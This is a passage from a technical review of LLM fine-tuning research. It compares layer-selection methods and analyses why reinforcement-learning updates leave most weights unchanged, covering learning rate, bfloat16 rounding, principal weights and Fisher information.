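2. Otherwise it draws layers at random, favouring those it has selected often before. It samples the probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\alpha_i = f_i + \delta$, where $f_i$ is the number of past selections of layer $i$ and $\delta$ is a small constant that keeps every layer in play.

The probability $\epsilon$ decays exponentially, and from the second epoch on the choice of layers depends only on past selections. Each selection makes a layer more likely to be selected again, so a layer that had large gradients early can keep being selected after its gradients have shrunk.

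Kumar and colleagues trained three small models on mathematics and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems:

| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama 3.2 1B | Phi-4-mini 3.8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaGradSelect, 10% of units per step | 50.7% | 50.1% | 84.5% |
| AdaGradSelect, 30% of units per step | 52.4% | 55.0% | 85.4% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 50.4% | 52.7% | 83.2% |
| Full fine-tuning | 51.5% | 54.4% | 85.4% |

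AdaGradSelect used 35% less GPU memory than full fine-tuning and trained about 12% faster. Most of the differences in accuracy between the two on GSM8K are smaller than the standard error, which is about 1.4 points for a score near 50% on the 1,319 test questions. Kumar and colleagues also didn't compare their choice with random layers, so updating a random 30% of the layers at each step might have worked as well.

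IR-Tuning, which Liu and Litman (2025) introduced in *Efficient Layer-wise LLM Fine-tuning for Revision Intention Prediction*, lets the number of trained layers vary too. It sorts the layers by gradient norm, tries every way to cut the list in two, and keeps the cut with the smallest sum of within-group variances. It then trains LoRA adapters in the group with the larger norms. If five layers had gradient norms of 10, 9, 3, 2 and 2, IR-Tuning would train the first two. By default, it repeats the selection at every training step.

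Liu and Litman trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to classify why a writer had revised a sentence. They used F1, a score that combines precision and recall, averaged over the classes. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Layers with adapters | Revisions of school essays | Revisions of articles |
|---|---|---|
| All 32 | 50.6 | 52.4 |
| IR-Tuning's choice | 50.2 | 49.2 |
| Four random layers | 33.5 | 48.9 |

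Adapters in all layers had a higher F1 than IR-Tuning for all three models on both datasets, so IR-Tuning's advantage is that it uses fewer resources. IR-Tuning beat random layers by a wide margin on the essays but only slightly on the articles. Even the large gap on the essays doesn't show that the gradient norm is a good way to choose layers, because IR-Tuning could train more than four layers.

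Liu and Litman also tried replacing the gradient norm with either the size of a layer's weights or the similarity between its input and output. No measure was best in every case. Similarity gave the highest F1 on the essays (52.4), and weight size gave the highest on the articles (52.6).

### Diagnosing the layers before training

A large gradient can simply mean that the vectors passing through a layer are large. For a linear adapter, the gradient is the product of an error signal and the adapter's input, so doubling the input doubles the gradient even if the error is the same. Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Guiding Layer Placement in Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, correct for this. With $\theta_l$ for the adapter's weights in layer $l$ and $\phi_l(x)$ for its input, their score is

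$$\mathrm{Res}_l = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_{\theta_l}L\|_2}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\phi_l(x)\|_2^2}}$$

The score estimates how much of the model's remaining error an adapter in that layer could correct. Xu and colleagues combine it with activation size, the resources needed for training and performance on earlier tasks in a "Layer Card". On GPT-2, building the card took 1.35 seconds, while fine-tuning with LoRA took about 20,000 seconds. Identifying the best range of scores still requires results from reference tasks.

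In GPT-2 the score was highest near the input and fell with depth, but the highest-scoring layers weren't the best ones to train. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the early layers' activations, which vary mostly along a few directions and so make an adapter there hard to train. They placed adapters in four layers at a time and scored the generated text with CIDEr, which measures its overlap with human-written references:

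| Four layers chosen | Medium, DART | Medium, E2E | Medium, WebNLG | Large, DART | Large, E2E | Large, WebNLG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores (near the input) | 2.01 | 1.74 | 2.62 | 2.40 | 2.20 | 2.98 |
| Middle scores | 2.41 | 2.16 | 2.86 | 2.53 | 2.38 | 3.29 |
| Lowest scores (near the output) | 1.50 | 1.66 | 1.35 | 1.82 | 1.99 | 1.89 |
| Spread evenly over the depth | 2.34 | 2.26 | 2.75 | 2.55 | 2.33 | 3.11 |
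| Random | 2.18 | 1.96 | 2.57 | 2.52 | 2.34 | 3.25 |

Every row has four layers, so this is a fair test of location. The middle layers beat the random ones by 10 to 11% on GPT-2 Medium, but by less than 2% on GPT-2 Large. The paper's headline improvement of up to 111% is relative to the last four layers, which were the worst choice. The improvement over random layers on the same task was 11%.

Xu and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to spread adapters out. If layers $S$ would bring a total gain of $\Delta_{add}$ when trained one at a time, training them together brings at least

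$$\Delta(S) \ge \frac{\Delta_{add}(S)}{1+\rho_S}$$

where $\rho_S$, a number below 1, measures how strongly the layers' effects on the loss interact. Neighbouring layers may partly correct the same error. If the interaction weakens with distance, spreading the adapters lowers $\rho_S$ and raises the guaranteed gain. The bound rests on a quadratic approximation of the loss, and it covers the worst case, so the actual gain from neighbouring layers may be just as large.

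The advice to use middle layers didn't carry over to larger models. On Qwen3-8B, adapters in the five highest-scoring layers, those nearest the input, reached 75.8% on GSM8K, while adapters in all layers reached 70.4%. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, adapters in the five highest-scoring layers reached 79.4%, and adapters in all layers reached 89.3%. On Llama 2 7B, no choice of five layers got above 8.8% on GSM8K, while adapters in all layers reached 20.2%. The raw gradient norm would have been a poor guide for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, because it was smallest in the early layers, which were the best ones to train.

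Shao, Wang and Fang (2026), in *Layer-Informed Fine-Tuning via Three-Stage Functional Segmentation of LLMs*, start from what the layers do. Their hypothesis is that early layers turn language into concepts, middle layers reason with the concepts, and the last layers turn the result back into language. They choose layers in three steps:

1. **Find the end of the first stage.** They give the model the same question in two languages and measure, layer by layer, how similar its internal vectors are. The similarity rises early, stays high through the middle and falls near the end. The boundary is the first point where the rise changes from speeding up to slowing down. For Llama 3 8B on one task, the similarity began 0.582, 0.640, 0.745, 0.772. The successive increases were 0.058, 0.105 and 0.027, which puts the boundary after the first two layers.
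2. **Separate the idle layers.** Where the vectors before and after a layer have a cosine similarity above 0.94, they classify the layer as idle. The layers after the idle ones form the last stage.
3. **Find the bottleneck.** They reduce the weights of one stage to 4-bit precision and measure accuracy, then reverse the test by reducing every stage except that one. They train the stage with the largest difference between the two accuracies.

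On GSM8K this procedure picked the first two layers of Llama 3 8B, with a difference of 3.1 points, ahead of 2.0 points for the active reasoning layers. The standard deviations of the accuracies were 1.5 to 2.5 points, so the choice could easily have gone the other way. It turned out well:

| Layers of Llama 3 8B with adapters | GSM8K | ProofWriter (logical deduction) |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 50.0% | 45.7% |
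| First 2 | 74.0% | 37.3% |
| Active reasoning (20 for GSM8K, 18 for ProofWriter) | 67.9% | 57.7% |
| Idle reasoning (8 for GSM8K, 10 for ProofWriter) | 65.2% | 48.1% |
| Last 2 | 56.5% | 46.4% |
| All 32 | 67.8% | 56.1% |

In the same model, training the first two layers worked best for mathematics and worst for logic. The first and last stages have two layers each, so comparing them shows the effect of location with the number of layers held fixed. Training the first two layers scored 17 points higher than training the last two on GSM8K and 9 points lower on ProofWriter.

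However, part of the gain on GSM8K may come from training fewer parameters. Shao and colleagues also tested AdaLoRA, a variant of LoRA that distributes its rank across the whole model according to estimated importance. With about as many trainable parameters as the adapters in the first two layers, it reached 72.4%, which is most of the improvement over ordinary LoRA in all layers, without confining the adapters to any stage.

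### Fixed subsets found by trial

A developer who wants to change one kind of behaviour can sometimes look for the layers that produce it. In *LinguaMap*, Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues (2026) wanted models to answer in the language of the question. When the instructions were in English and the question in another language, Qwen3-32B answered 60.5% of a set of knowledge questions correctly, but only 8.4% of its answers were in the right language.

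To find where the model settles on a language, they used the logit lens, which converts a layer's vectors into token probabilities as if that layer were the last. English dominated until about layer 55 of 64, after which the probability of the intended language rose. They then tried training the last one to five layers and chose one to three, depending on the model.

With only a few late layers trained, Qwen3-32B used the right language on 99.6% of the same kind of prompt and answered 74.4% correctly, compared with 99.9% and 78.8% after full fine-tuning. This fixed the language almost completely but brought less of the gain in accuracy. Training random layers instead lowered average task scores to below 2%, far lower than before any training. Such a severe collapse suggests that the training itself went wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how the last layers compare with random layers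 that train normally.

In *LLaMAX2*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2025) wanted to improve Qwen3's translation without harming its reasoning. They first trained each layer alone on translated sentence pairs. Training the middle layers, especially layer 20, made translation much worse. Gradients in the query, key and value projections were also largest around layer 20. They therefore froze the middle layers and trained the four layers nearest the input, then the fifteen nearest the output.

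The 8-billion-parameter model's score for translation into Swahili rose from 3.5 to 18.6 on spBLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. For Thai, which the model already handled well, the score fell from 29.9 to 27.8. Average performance on seven other multilingual tasks rose by more than a point, and scores on 15 reasoning datasets stayed about the same. Gao and colleagues report better translation than with LoRA or full fine-tuning on the same data.

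Gao and colleagues take a large gradient as a reason to freeze a layer, while Kumar and colleagues (AdaGradSelect) and Liu and Litman (IR-Tuning) take it as a reason to train one. A large gradient shows only that a small step in that layer would change the loss on the new data quickly. It doesn't show whether many steps would end well or how they would affect the model's other abilities. The single-layer trials are therefore better evidence for freezing the middle layers than the gradients are.

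### Attention or MLP modules

Developers must still decide which modules to train within the chosen layers. LoRA adapters on the attention projections alone were enough for GPT-3 but not for LLaMA 7B, which did better with adapters on every linear module.

Comparisons of attention and MLP adapters often confuse the effect of location with the effect of size. At equal rank, adapters on the three MLP matrices of a Qwen3-1.7B layer have 1.7 times as many trainable parameters as adapters on its four attention matrices. *LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) separates the two effects by comparing adapters of similar size. In Llama 3.1 8B, rank-256 adapters on attention learned less well than rank-128 adapters on the MLPs, although both had about the same number of parameters. Adding attention adapters to MLP adapters brought no further improvement. These results suggest that the MLPs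 are the better place for adapters when a model is learning new material.

Preserving a model's existing abilities can favour a different choice of layers. In *How to Teach Large Multimodal Models New Skills* (2025), Zhu, Gong and colleagues taught five new skills to models that process images and text, and tracked the models' scores on eight general benchmarks. Training only the attention projections gave strong gains on the new skills while largely preserving the general scores. So did training the MLP's gate- and up-projections with the down-projection frozen.

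The second result suggests that a model can learn a lot without forgetting much, even when the trained matrices, the gate- and up-projections, hold two-thirds of the MLP's weights. A possible reason is that the down-projection writes the MLP's output directly into the residual stream. Freezing it limits the directions in which the MLP can move the stream, although training the other two matrices can still change how far the stream moves in those directions.

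### Do the recommendations contradict each other?

Taken together, the advice covers every part of the model:

| Layers recommended | Study | Model and task | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block | Lee and colleagues | Image classifiers, corrupted images | Accuracy on the new data |
| Last layer | Lee and colleagues | Image classifiers, changed labels | Accuracy on the new data |
| Mostly early, reselected at each step | Kumar and colleagues | Small language models, mathematics | Accuracy, time, memory |
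| Middle, or spread evenly | Xu and colleagues | GPT-2, text from structured data | Text quality, time, memory |
| First five | Xu and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, mathematics | Accuracy, training speed |
| First two | Shao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, mathematics | Accuracy, time |
| Middle 18 to 20 | Shao and colleagues | Llama 3 8B, logic | Accuracy, time |
| Last one to three | Tamo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B and BLOOM, output language | Language and accuracy |
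| First four and last fifteen | Gao and colleagues | Qwen3, translation | Translation and general abilities |
| Those with the largest gradients, reselected at each step | Liu and Litman | Three models, classifying revisions | F1, memory |

Different goals explain part of the disagreement. The results fit the three-stage picture, with the last layers used for choosing the output language, the first and last layers for translation, and the middle layers for deduction. Another goal is to save memory. Placing adapters in the last layers of GPT-2 Medium instead of the first layers reduced peak memory by about 56%, because training could skip most of the backward pass, but it usually gave worse text.

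The best layers to train depend on the model as well as the goal. On GSM8K, training a few early layers beat training all of them in Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, but Llama 2 7B learned far less from training five layers than from training all of them. In Qwen2-7B, every choice that Shao and colleagues tried lowered the score, from 78.9% before training to between 72.3% and 77.5%. This is plausibly because the models had different amounts to learn. If a model already solves most of the problems, fine-tuning may do more harm than good, and training fewer layers limits the harm. A model that solves few of them needs more capacity for learning.

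Most of these studies would not have detected damage to unrelated abilities. Gao and colleagues tested a wide range of general abilities, but Lee and colleagues measured only accuracy on the new data, and Xu and colleagues leave forgetting to future work. The advice to train early layers because they learn mathematics well therefore does not contradict the advice to freeze them because other abilities depend on them.

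Comparisons with random layers are also rare. The clearest one that keeps the number of layers equal comes from the GPT-2 experiments by Xu and colleagues. In the larger model, the advantage of a good choice over a random one nearly disappeared, but training the last four layers was still much worse than training random ones. For a new model and task, evenly spaced layers are a sensible starting point, and a short trial of several placements with the same number of layers is more informative than a gradient ranking alone.

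## Where do updates land when every weight is free to change?

Even when every weight is free to change, training may leave most of them unchanged. The clearest examples come from reinforcement learning, in which a model usually writes its own answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains on given example answers, tends to change far more weights. The difference is in how many individual weights change, not how many layers, and much of it depends on the learning rate and the number format in which the weights are stored.

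### Few weights, but in every layer

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan et al., 2025) compared ten publicly released models with their versions from before reinforcement learning. A weight counted as unchanged if it differed by no more than $10^{-5}$. Between 68.5 and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 6 to 15% after SFT. In DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained for about 8,000 steps, 86.0% of the weights were unchanged.

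A sparse update of this kind is spread across nearly all the layers. In the two models that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, nearly all the layers and matrices had a similar share of changed weights. The exception was the normalisation gains, which hardly changed. Ranking the layers by their share of changed weights would therefore give little reason to prefer one over another, and training a few whole layers would not imitate the update that reinforcement learning produced.

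Which weights change depends partly on the starting model. When two runs differed only in their random seed, 60.5% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 36.7% expected by chance. When the seed, the data and the algorithm all differed, 59.1% of one run's changed weights also changed in the other, compared with 23.0% by chance. But about 40% of the changed weights differed between runs with different seeds, so learning the task evidently doesn't require changing one exact set of weights.

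Mukherjee and colleagues then retrained the original model, using a mask to freeze every weight that had not changed in the full run. They did this for DPO, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, and for PRIME, a form of reinforcement learning that also rewards intermediate steps. Average test scores were slightly higher than after full training, at 41.9% versus 40.3% for DPO and 72.2% versus 69.8% for PRIME.

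The two versions of each model also agreed on 94.0% of their final weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, but the mask froze most of the weights, so those matched automatically. If the runs were about as sparse as the released DPO and PRIME models, only about two-thirds of the trainable weights agreed for DPO and 60% for PRIME. The experiment shows that the selected weights are sufficient for learning the task, but not that they are necessary. It also saves no training, because finding the mask required a full training run.

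### What 16-bit storage hides

Models like these usually store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two to three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring values grows with the size of the weight. Near 0.02 the gap is about 0.00012, so a stored weight changes only if training moves it by more than about 0.00006. Reinforcement learning typically uses a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, and at that rate AdamW moves a weight by at most roughly 0.000001 per step.

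Whether such small steps can add up depends on how the training software stores the weights. *Precision-Aware Learning Rate Transfer Across Block Count in LLM Post-Training* (2026) examines how two set-ups affect the best learning rate. If training keeps a 32-bit master copy of the weights, every weight can move. If it updates the bfloat16 weights directly, rounding discards the small steps, and training needs a larger learning rate to compensate.

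Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, object that a fixed tolerance of $10^{-5}$ is unreliable for numbers in this format. Below about 0.002, bfloat16 can represent changes smaller than $10^{-5}$, and the tolerance treats them as no change. Zhu and colleagues instead count a weight as unchanged only if

$$|\hat w - w| \le 10^{-3}\max(|w|, |\hat w|)$$

where $w$ and $\hat w$ are its values before and after training. Any two different bfloat16 values differ by more than this, so the test amounts to exact equality. By this count, 36 to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6 to 18.8% after SFT. The gap between the two kinds of training remains, but reinforcement learning looks less sparse than before.

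The appendix to Mukherjee and colleagues' paper supports the objection. For one model trained on mathematics, the share of weights counted as unchanged falls from 80.8% at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$ to 52.5% at $10^{-8}$. For others, such as DeepSeek's mathematics model, the share hardly changes.

Zhu and colleagues also raised the learning rate so that more changes would be large enough to survive rounding, and the sparsity largely disappeared. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) identifies the learning rate as the main factor controlling sparsity, and cites a finding that training entirely in 32-bit precision eliminates it. Reinforcement learning updates tend to be sparse in practice because the training needs small learning rates. In that paper's experiments, rates above about $5 \times 10^{-6}$ made training unstable.

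### Gradients, accumulated changes and visible changes

A weight can have a large gradient without moving far, and an update can leave its stored value unchanged. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* reports that gradients in reinforcement learning are dense even though the visible updates are sparse. An unchanged weight therefore doesn't show that its gradient was zero.

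AdamW widens the gap between gradients and changes because it divides each gradient by that weight's typical recent gradient size. A weight with consistently small gradients can move as far as one with large gradients. What matters more is whether the gradient keeps the same sign. Over 1,000 steps at a learning rate of $10^{-6}$, steps in one direction add up to about 0.001, while steps with random signs typically leave a net change of about 0.00003. Three hypothetical weights show how the quantities can come apart:

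| Weight | Gradient | Net change | Change needed to be visible | Stored value changes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | Large, random sign | 0.00003 | 0.00006 | No |
| 0.02 | Small, constant sign | 0.001 | 0.00006 | Yes |
| 0.001 | Small, random sign | 0.00003 | 0.000004 | Yes |

The weight with the largest gradient is the only one that appears unchanged. The last weight moves no further than the first, but its change is visible because the weight is small. These figures assume a 32-bit master copy, so rounding can produce sparse updates even if no step is lost during training. This weakens one of Zhu and colleagues' arguments, which is that precision alone cannot explain sparsity because their software accumulates gradients and keeps optimiser states in 32 bits.

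Sparsity also doesn't measure how concentrated the changes are. *Dense Supervision, Sparse Updates* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a small reasoning model. The 5% of weights that changed most accounted for 35% of the total squared change after SFT and 58% after on-policy distillation, in which a teacher model grades the student's own responses.

### A stable pattern of rows and columns

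Zhu and colleagues' main claim is that a pretrained model tends to change in the same places however it is trained, and that sparsity is a side effect of this more stable pattern. They compared five reinforcement-learning runs that started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model but used different data and algorithms. For each pair of runs, they divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the query projection of the 13th layer, this overlap averaged 0.58. Two runs that each changed a random 60% of the weights would have an overlap of about 0.43, which matches the chance level Zhu and colleagues calculated. The other matrices in the layer had similar overlaps, so the agreement is clearly above chance but far from complete.

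The shared changes formed stripes. Certain rows of the query, key and value projections and certain columns of the output projection changed in most runs. The stripes appeared early in training and grew denser without moving. Llama and Mistral models had them too. The stripes are a pattern within matrices, so they are compatible with the finding that all layers change to a similar extent.

### The three-gate theory

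To explain the pattern, Zhu and colleagues propose that an update in reinforcement learning passes through three "gates":

1. **A limit on the change in output.** Training on the model's own responses keeps each step close to the current model in KL divergence, even without an explicit penalty.
2. **The geometry of the pretrained model.** Steps go mainly in directions where the loss curves little, and so avoid the strongest structures in each weight matrix.
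3. **Precision.** Rounding hides the smallest changes, which makes the uneven update look sparse.

The first gate uses Fisher information. If a step $\delta$ changes the output by a KL divergence of at most $K$, then approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta^\top F\delta \le K \quad\Rightarrow\quad \|\delta\| \le \sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where $\mu$ is the lowest Fisher information in any direction available to the update. The limit is tight only if $\mu$ is not too small. In the earlier two-token model, raising both logits equally has no Fisher information at all, so a limit on KL divergence wouldn't restrict that change.

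For the second gate, Zhu and colleagues rely on the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple rank-1 matrices ordered by strength. A standard theorem limits how far an update $\Delta W$ can rotate the directions of the $k$ strongest:

$$\sin\Theta \le \frac{\|\Delta W\|_2}{\sigma_k - \sigma_{k+1}}$$

Here $\sigma_k$ is the strength of the $k$-th component. Small updates therefore preserve the main directions, and reinforcement learning did rotate them much less than SFT. But the theorem holds for any small update, however it was produced, so it doesn't explain why particular weights change.

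### Do updates avoid the principal weights?

A more specific prediction is that updates avoid the principal weights, which Zhu and colleagues find by keeping only the strongest components of a matrix and selecting the largest entries of the result. Earlier work found that disturbing these weights severely damages reasoning, so Zhu and colleagues use them as a stand-in for weights where the loss has high curvature. They did not measure the curvature itself, which they consider too computationally demanding for models that write long answers. A later paper, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026), reports direct measurements of Fisher information on Qwen3-1.7B-Base.

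The changed weights included fewer principal weights than expected by chance, and more weights close to zero. Rounding would also produce this result, since smaller changes to small weights can survive rounding, and principal weights are often large. When Zhu and colleagues left out the principal weights that were themselves close to zero, the overlap between changed and principal weights fell further. This fits their theory, but also the simpler rounding explanation.

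Zhu and colleagues tested the role of geometry by scrambling the weights of two layers in Qwen3-4B-Base without altering what the model computed. Within each attention head, they multiplied the value projection by a rotation $R$ and undid the rotation in the output projection:

$$(W_V R)(R^\top W_O) = W_V W_O$$

They also changed the order of the heads in one of the layers. They then trained the scrambled model and compared the locations of its updates with those in the original. The overlap fell to chance level in the scrambled layers and stayed high in the others.

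This is good evidence that the pattern depends on how the pretrained weights are arranged, not only on the task or on what the model computes, but it is weaker evidence that curvature is the reason. Reordering the heads moves their weights to new positions, so the overlap would fall even if training changed exactly the same weights. Rotation avoids this problem, but it mixes large and small weights into new values and so also changes which weights can pass the rounding threshold. Repeating the experiment and comparing the updates in 32-bit precision could help separate the effect of curvature from that of rounding.

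### Training only the principal weights

Masks provide a more direct test because they fix which weights can change. Zhu and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with several masks, all computed from the original weights. The scores are averages over four mathematics tests:

| Weights free to change | Share of weights | After 320 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
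| All | 100% | 57.4% | 58.6% |
| Principal only | 50% | 53.8% | 55.4% |
| Non-principal only | 50% | 55.4% | 56.9% |
| Low-magnitude only | 58.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% |
| Non-principal or low-magnitude | 74.0% | 56.2% | 58.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the principal and non-principal halves, because they have the same number of weights. Training the non-principal half gave scores 1.6 points higher than training the principal half after 320 steps, and 1.5 points higher after 500. Training only the principal half also moved the model away from its starting behaviour more slowly. These score differences are in the direction the theory predicts, but they are small, and training only the principal half still came within about four points of full training. The low-magnitude mask did better than the non-principal mask, but it also had more trainable weights.

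Zhu and colleagues found a similar problem with PiSSA, a LoRA variant that initializes its adapters along a weight matrix's strongest directions. In reinforcement learning, PiSSA did not clearly outperform ordinary LoRA, and training often collapsed earlier at higher learning rates. Methods that target the strongest directions may therefore suit SFT better than reinforcement learning.

### Is on-policy training the cause?

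Mukherjee and colleagues attribute sparse updates mainly to training on text that the model already considers likely. On-policy training does this by using the current model's own responses. SFT can do it too. When a Qwen model was trained on a selection of its own answers, 91.2% of its weights stayed the same. In contrast, DPO on unfamiliar answers left only about 7% unchanged. A penalty for moving away from the original model had little effect on the share of unchanged weights, which was 69.8% with the penalty and 68.8% without it. But most of the evidence comes from public models, whose training also differed in other ways.

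On-policy distillation helps separate these factors. A student model writes the responses, as in reinforcement learning, but a teacher model provides feedback on every token, which makes the training signal as dense as in SFT. Yu and colleagues found that in seven models trained this way, 64 to 83% of the weights were unchanged at a tolerance of $10^{-5}$. Dense feedback therefore doesn't necessarily produce a dense update. The changes were again spread across layers and modules.

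Six of their comparisons start from the same 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. The last two columns show what share of the changed weights belonged to the top 10% of principal weights and to the 10% closest to zero, so chance would give 10% in both:

| Training and source of answers or feedback | Unchanged weights | Relative size of update | Principal | Near zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on DeepScaleR's answers | 26.6% | 0.83% | 8.8% | 11.8% |
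| Reinforcement learning (DeepScaleR) | 77.9% | 0.07% | 5.3% | 29.7% |
| On-policy distillation from DeepScaleR | 83.0% | 0.05% | 5.0% | 36.7% |
| SFT on JustRL's answers | 29.0% | 0.72% | 8.5% | 12.2% |
| Reinforcement learning (JustRL) | 34.7% | 0.50% | 8.4% | 14.4% |
| On-policy distillation from JustRL | 69.8% | 0.12% | 5.8% | 22.6% |

The models behind the 83.0% and 26.6% figures both learned from DeepScaleR, a stronger version of the same model, on the same problems. But SFT used a learning rate of $10^{-5}$ for three epochs, while distillation used $10^{-6}$ for one. The learning rate alone could account for much of the difference.

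JustRL's reinforcement learning produced an update almost as large as that of SFT, changed almost as many weights, and avoided principal weights no more than SFT did. In these six models, sparsity and avoidance of principal weights are more closely related to the size of the update than to the type of training. SFT also does not target principal weights here, contrary to Zhu and colleagues' description. Its share of principal weights is slightly below chance, although an update that changes most weights cannot be far from chance.

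Retraining with a mask also worked for distillation. When only the weights that had changed in the full run could be updated, the reasoning model's accuracy on two mathematics competitions peaked at 35.1%, compared with 35.5% for full training and 32.9% for a random mask of the same size.

A sparse update can have nearly full rank even if a few directions account for most of its effect, because scattered changes easily raise a matrix's rank. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the update matrices had over 99% of the maximum possible rank, but this does not rule out replacing them with a low-rank method such as LoRA. Yu and colleagues kept only the strongest 1% of the components of the distillation update and scaled them up to the update's original size. On the 2024 competition, the resulting model scored 41.5%, compared with 39.4% after full distillation and 29.2% before training. The same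 operation on the SFT update reduced the score to 1.7%. That update was about 17 times as large and had to be scaled up more, so the drop may partly reflect its size.

In *On the Geometry of On-Policy Distillation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that SFT left 8.1% of Qwen3-8B's weights unchanged, on-policy distillation 51.6% and reinforcement learning 77.2%. SFT again had a learning rate ten times as high as the other two methods. Distillation and reinforcement learning started from the same model and used the same learning rate, so the rate doesn't explain the difference between them. Their different objectives might, but their batch sizes and numbers of steps also differed.

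Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026) tested the on-policy explanation more directly in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*. They distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama models into 1-billion-parameter students and varied only which model wrote the responses, how the loss compared the two models' probabilities, and the learning rate. They ran each combination with three random seeds. At a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, 85.3 to 89.6% of weights moved by less than $10^{-6}$, compared with only 51.9 to 60.0% at $5 \times 10^{-5}$. In every matched comparison, training on the teacher's responses produced updates at least as sparse as training on the student's own.

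This is the strongest evidence against on-policy data as the main cause of sparsity. It doesn't cover every case, because the students were small and learned from the teacher's full probabilities rather than the fixed answers used in ordinary SFT. The learning rate also had the largest effect on forgetting. Average scores on seven unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at the lower rate but fell by 11.2 to 14.0 points at the higher one. Sparse updates and low forgetting can therefore occur together because small steps cause both, even if leaving most weights unchanged doesn't itself protect old abilities.

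## Do the largest learning signals fall on high-Fisher weights?

Weights with high Fisher information tend to receive the largest gradients. In a small language model trained on mathematics, the top 1% of weights by Fisher information included almost half of the top 1% by gradient, and training only that 1% brought nearly the full benefit. These weights may not change the most, however, because AdamW rescales the gradients. The evidence is about individual weights, and much less is known about whole layers.

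### Why low Fisher information limits the gradient

Zhang and colleagues prove that a weight with low Fisher information must have a small expected gradient. Let $h_i$ be weight $i$'s entry in the score, the gradient of the log-probability of a response, so that $F_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i^2]$ is its model Fisher. For several kinds of training, the expected gradient has the form

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}\big[a(x,y)\,h_i(x,y)\big]$$

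The average runs over prompts $x$ and the model's own responses $y$. The signal $a$ depends on the training method but is the same for every weight.

In reinforcement learning, training raises the average reward $r$, and differentiating that average gives $g_i = \mathbb{E}[r\,h_i]$. The score $h_i$ averages to zero for any prompt, so subtracting the prompt's mean reward $\bar r(x)$ from $r$ doesn't change $g_i$. This gives the signal $a = r - \bar r(x)$.

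In SFT the answers come from a dataset with distribution $\nu$, not from the model's distribution $\pi$. Weighting each response by $w = \nu/\pi$ turns the average over the dataset into an average over the model's responses:

$$g_i = \mathbb{E}_{\nu}[h_i] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[w\,h_i] = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[(w-1)\,h_i]$$

Here the signal is $a = w - 1$. In both cases the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which limits the average of a product, gives

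$$|g_i| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

The first factor is the scale of the signal, which is the same for all weights. So if one weight has a hundredth of another's Fisher information, its maximum gradient is a tenth as large.

High Fisher information allows a large gradient but doesn't guarantee one. If $\rho_i$ is the correlation between the signal and the weight's score, then

$$g_i = \rho_i\,\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i}$$

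A weight that strongly affects whether a solution begins with "So" or "Thus" would have high Fisher information. But if the choice of word doesn't affect whether the solution is correct, $\rho_i$ and the gradient are close to zero.

The two-token model from earlier, which is 90% confident in A, shows both cases. Suppose A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The signal has a scale of 0.3 and $\sqrt{F_1}$ is also 0.3, so the limit is their product, 0.09. The gradient is also 0.09, because with only two answers the reward and the score are perfectly correlated. If both tokens earn 1, the Fisher information is still 0.09 but the gradient is zero.

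The bound is much more informative for reinforcement learning than for SFT. When rewards are 0 or 1, the signal's scale is at most 0.5. For SFT on one fixed answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, the squared scale is $1/\pi(y\mid x) - 1$. If the answer has 200 tokens and the model gives each a probability of 0.8, the scale is about 5 billion, which is too large for the bound to rule anything out. Zhang and colleagues ran their experiments on reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation, so the link remains untested for ordinary SFT.

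### How far the two rankings overlap

The main experiment used Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a model without instruction training, and a training set of 8,513 mathematics problems. To estimate the model Fisher, Zhang and colleagues had the model write one response to each of 800 problems, squared the gradient of each response's log-probability, and averaged the squares. They computed the reinforcement-learning gradient from 300 different problems with eight responses each, marked right or wrong. They then ranked all the model's weights together, once by Fisher information and once by the absolute size of the gradient.

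Of the 1% of weights with the largest gradients (17.2 million), 47.4% were also in the top 1% by Fisher information, compared with 1% expected by chance. Overlap was also far above chance at cutoffs from 0.05% to 5%, and at four later points in training.

Part of this overlap may come from noise. With $N$ responses, the estimated gradient of a weight varies around its true value by roughly

$$\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[a^2]}\;\sqrt{F_i/N}$$

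Even if every true gradient were zero, the weights with high Fisher information would therefore tend to have the largest estimated gradients. One could check for this by estimating the gradient on two separate sets of problems and counting only the weights whose estimates are large and have the same sign in both.

Noise also affects the training gradients, since each step used only four problems with eight responses each. The 47.4% is therefore good evidence that individual gradients are large on high-Fisher weights, but weaker evidence that these weights have the largest average gradients, which matter more over many steps.

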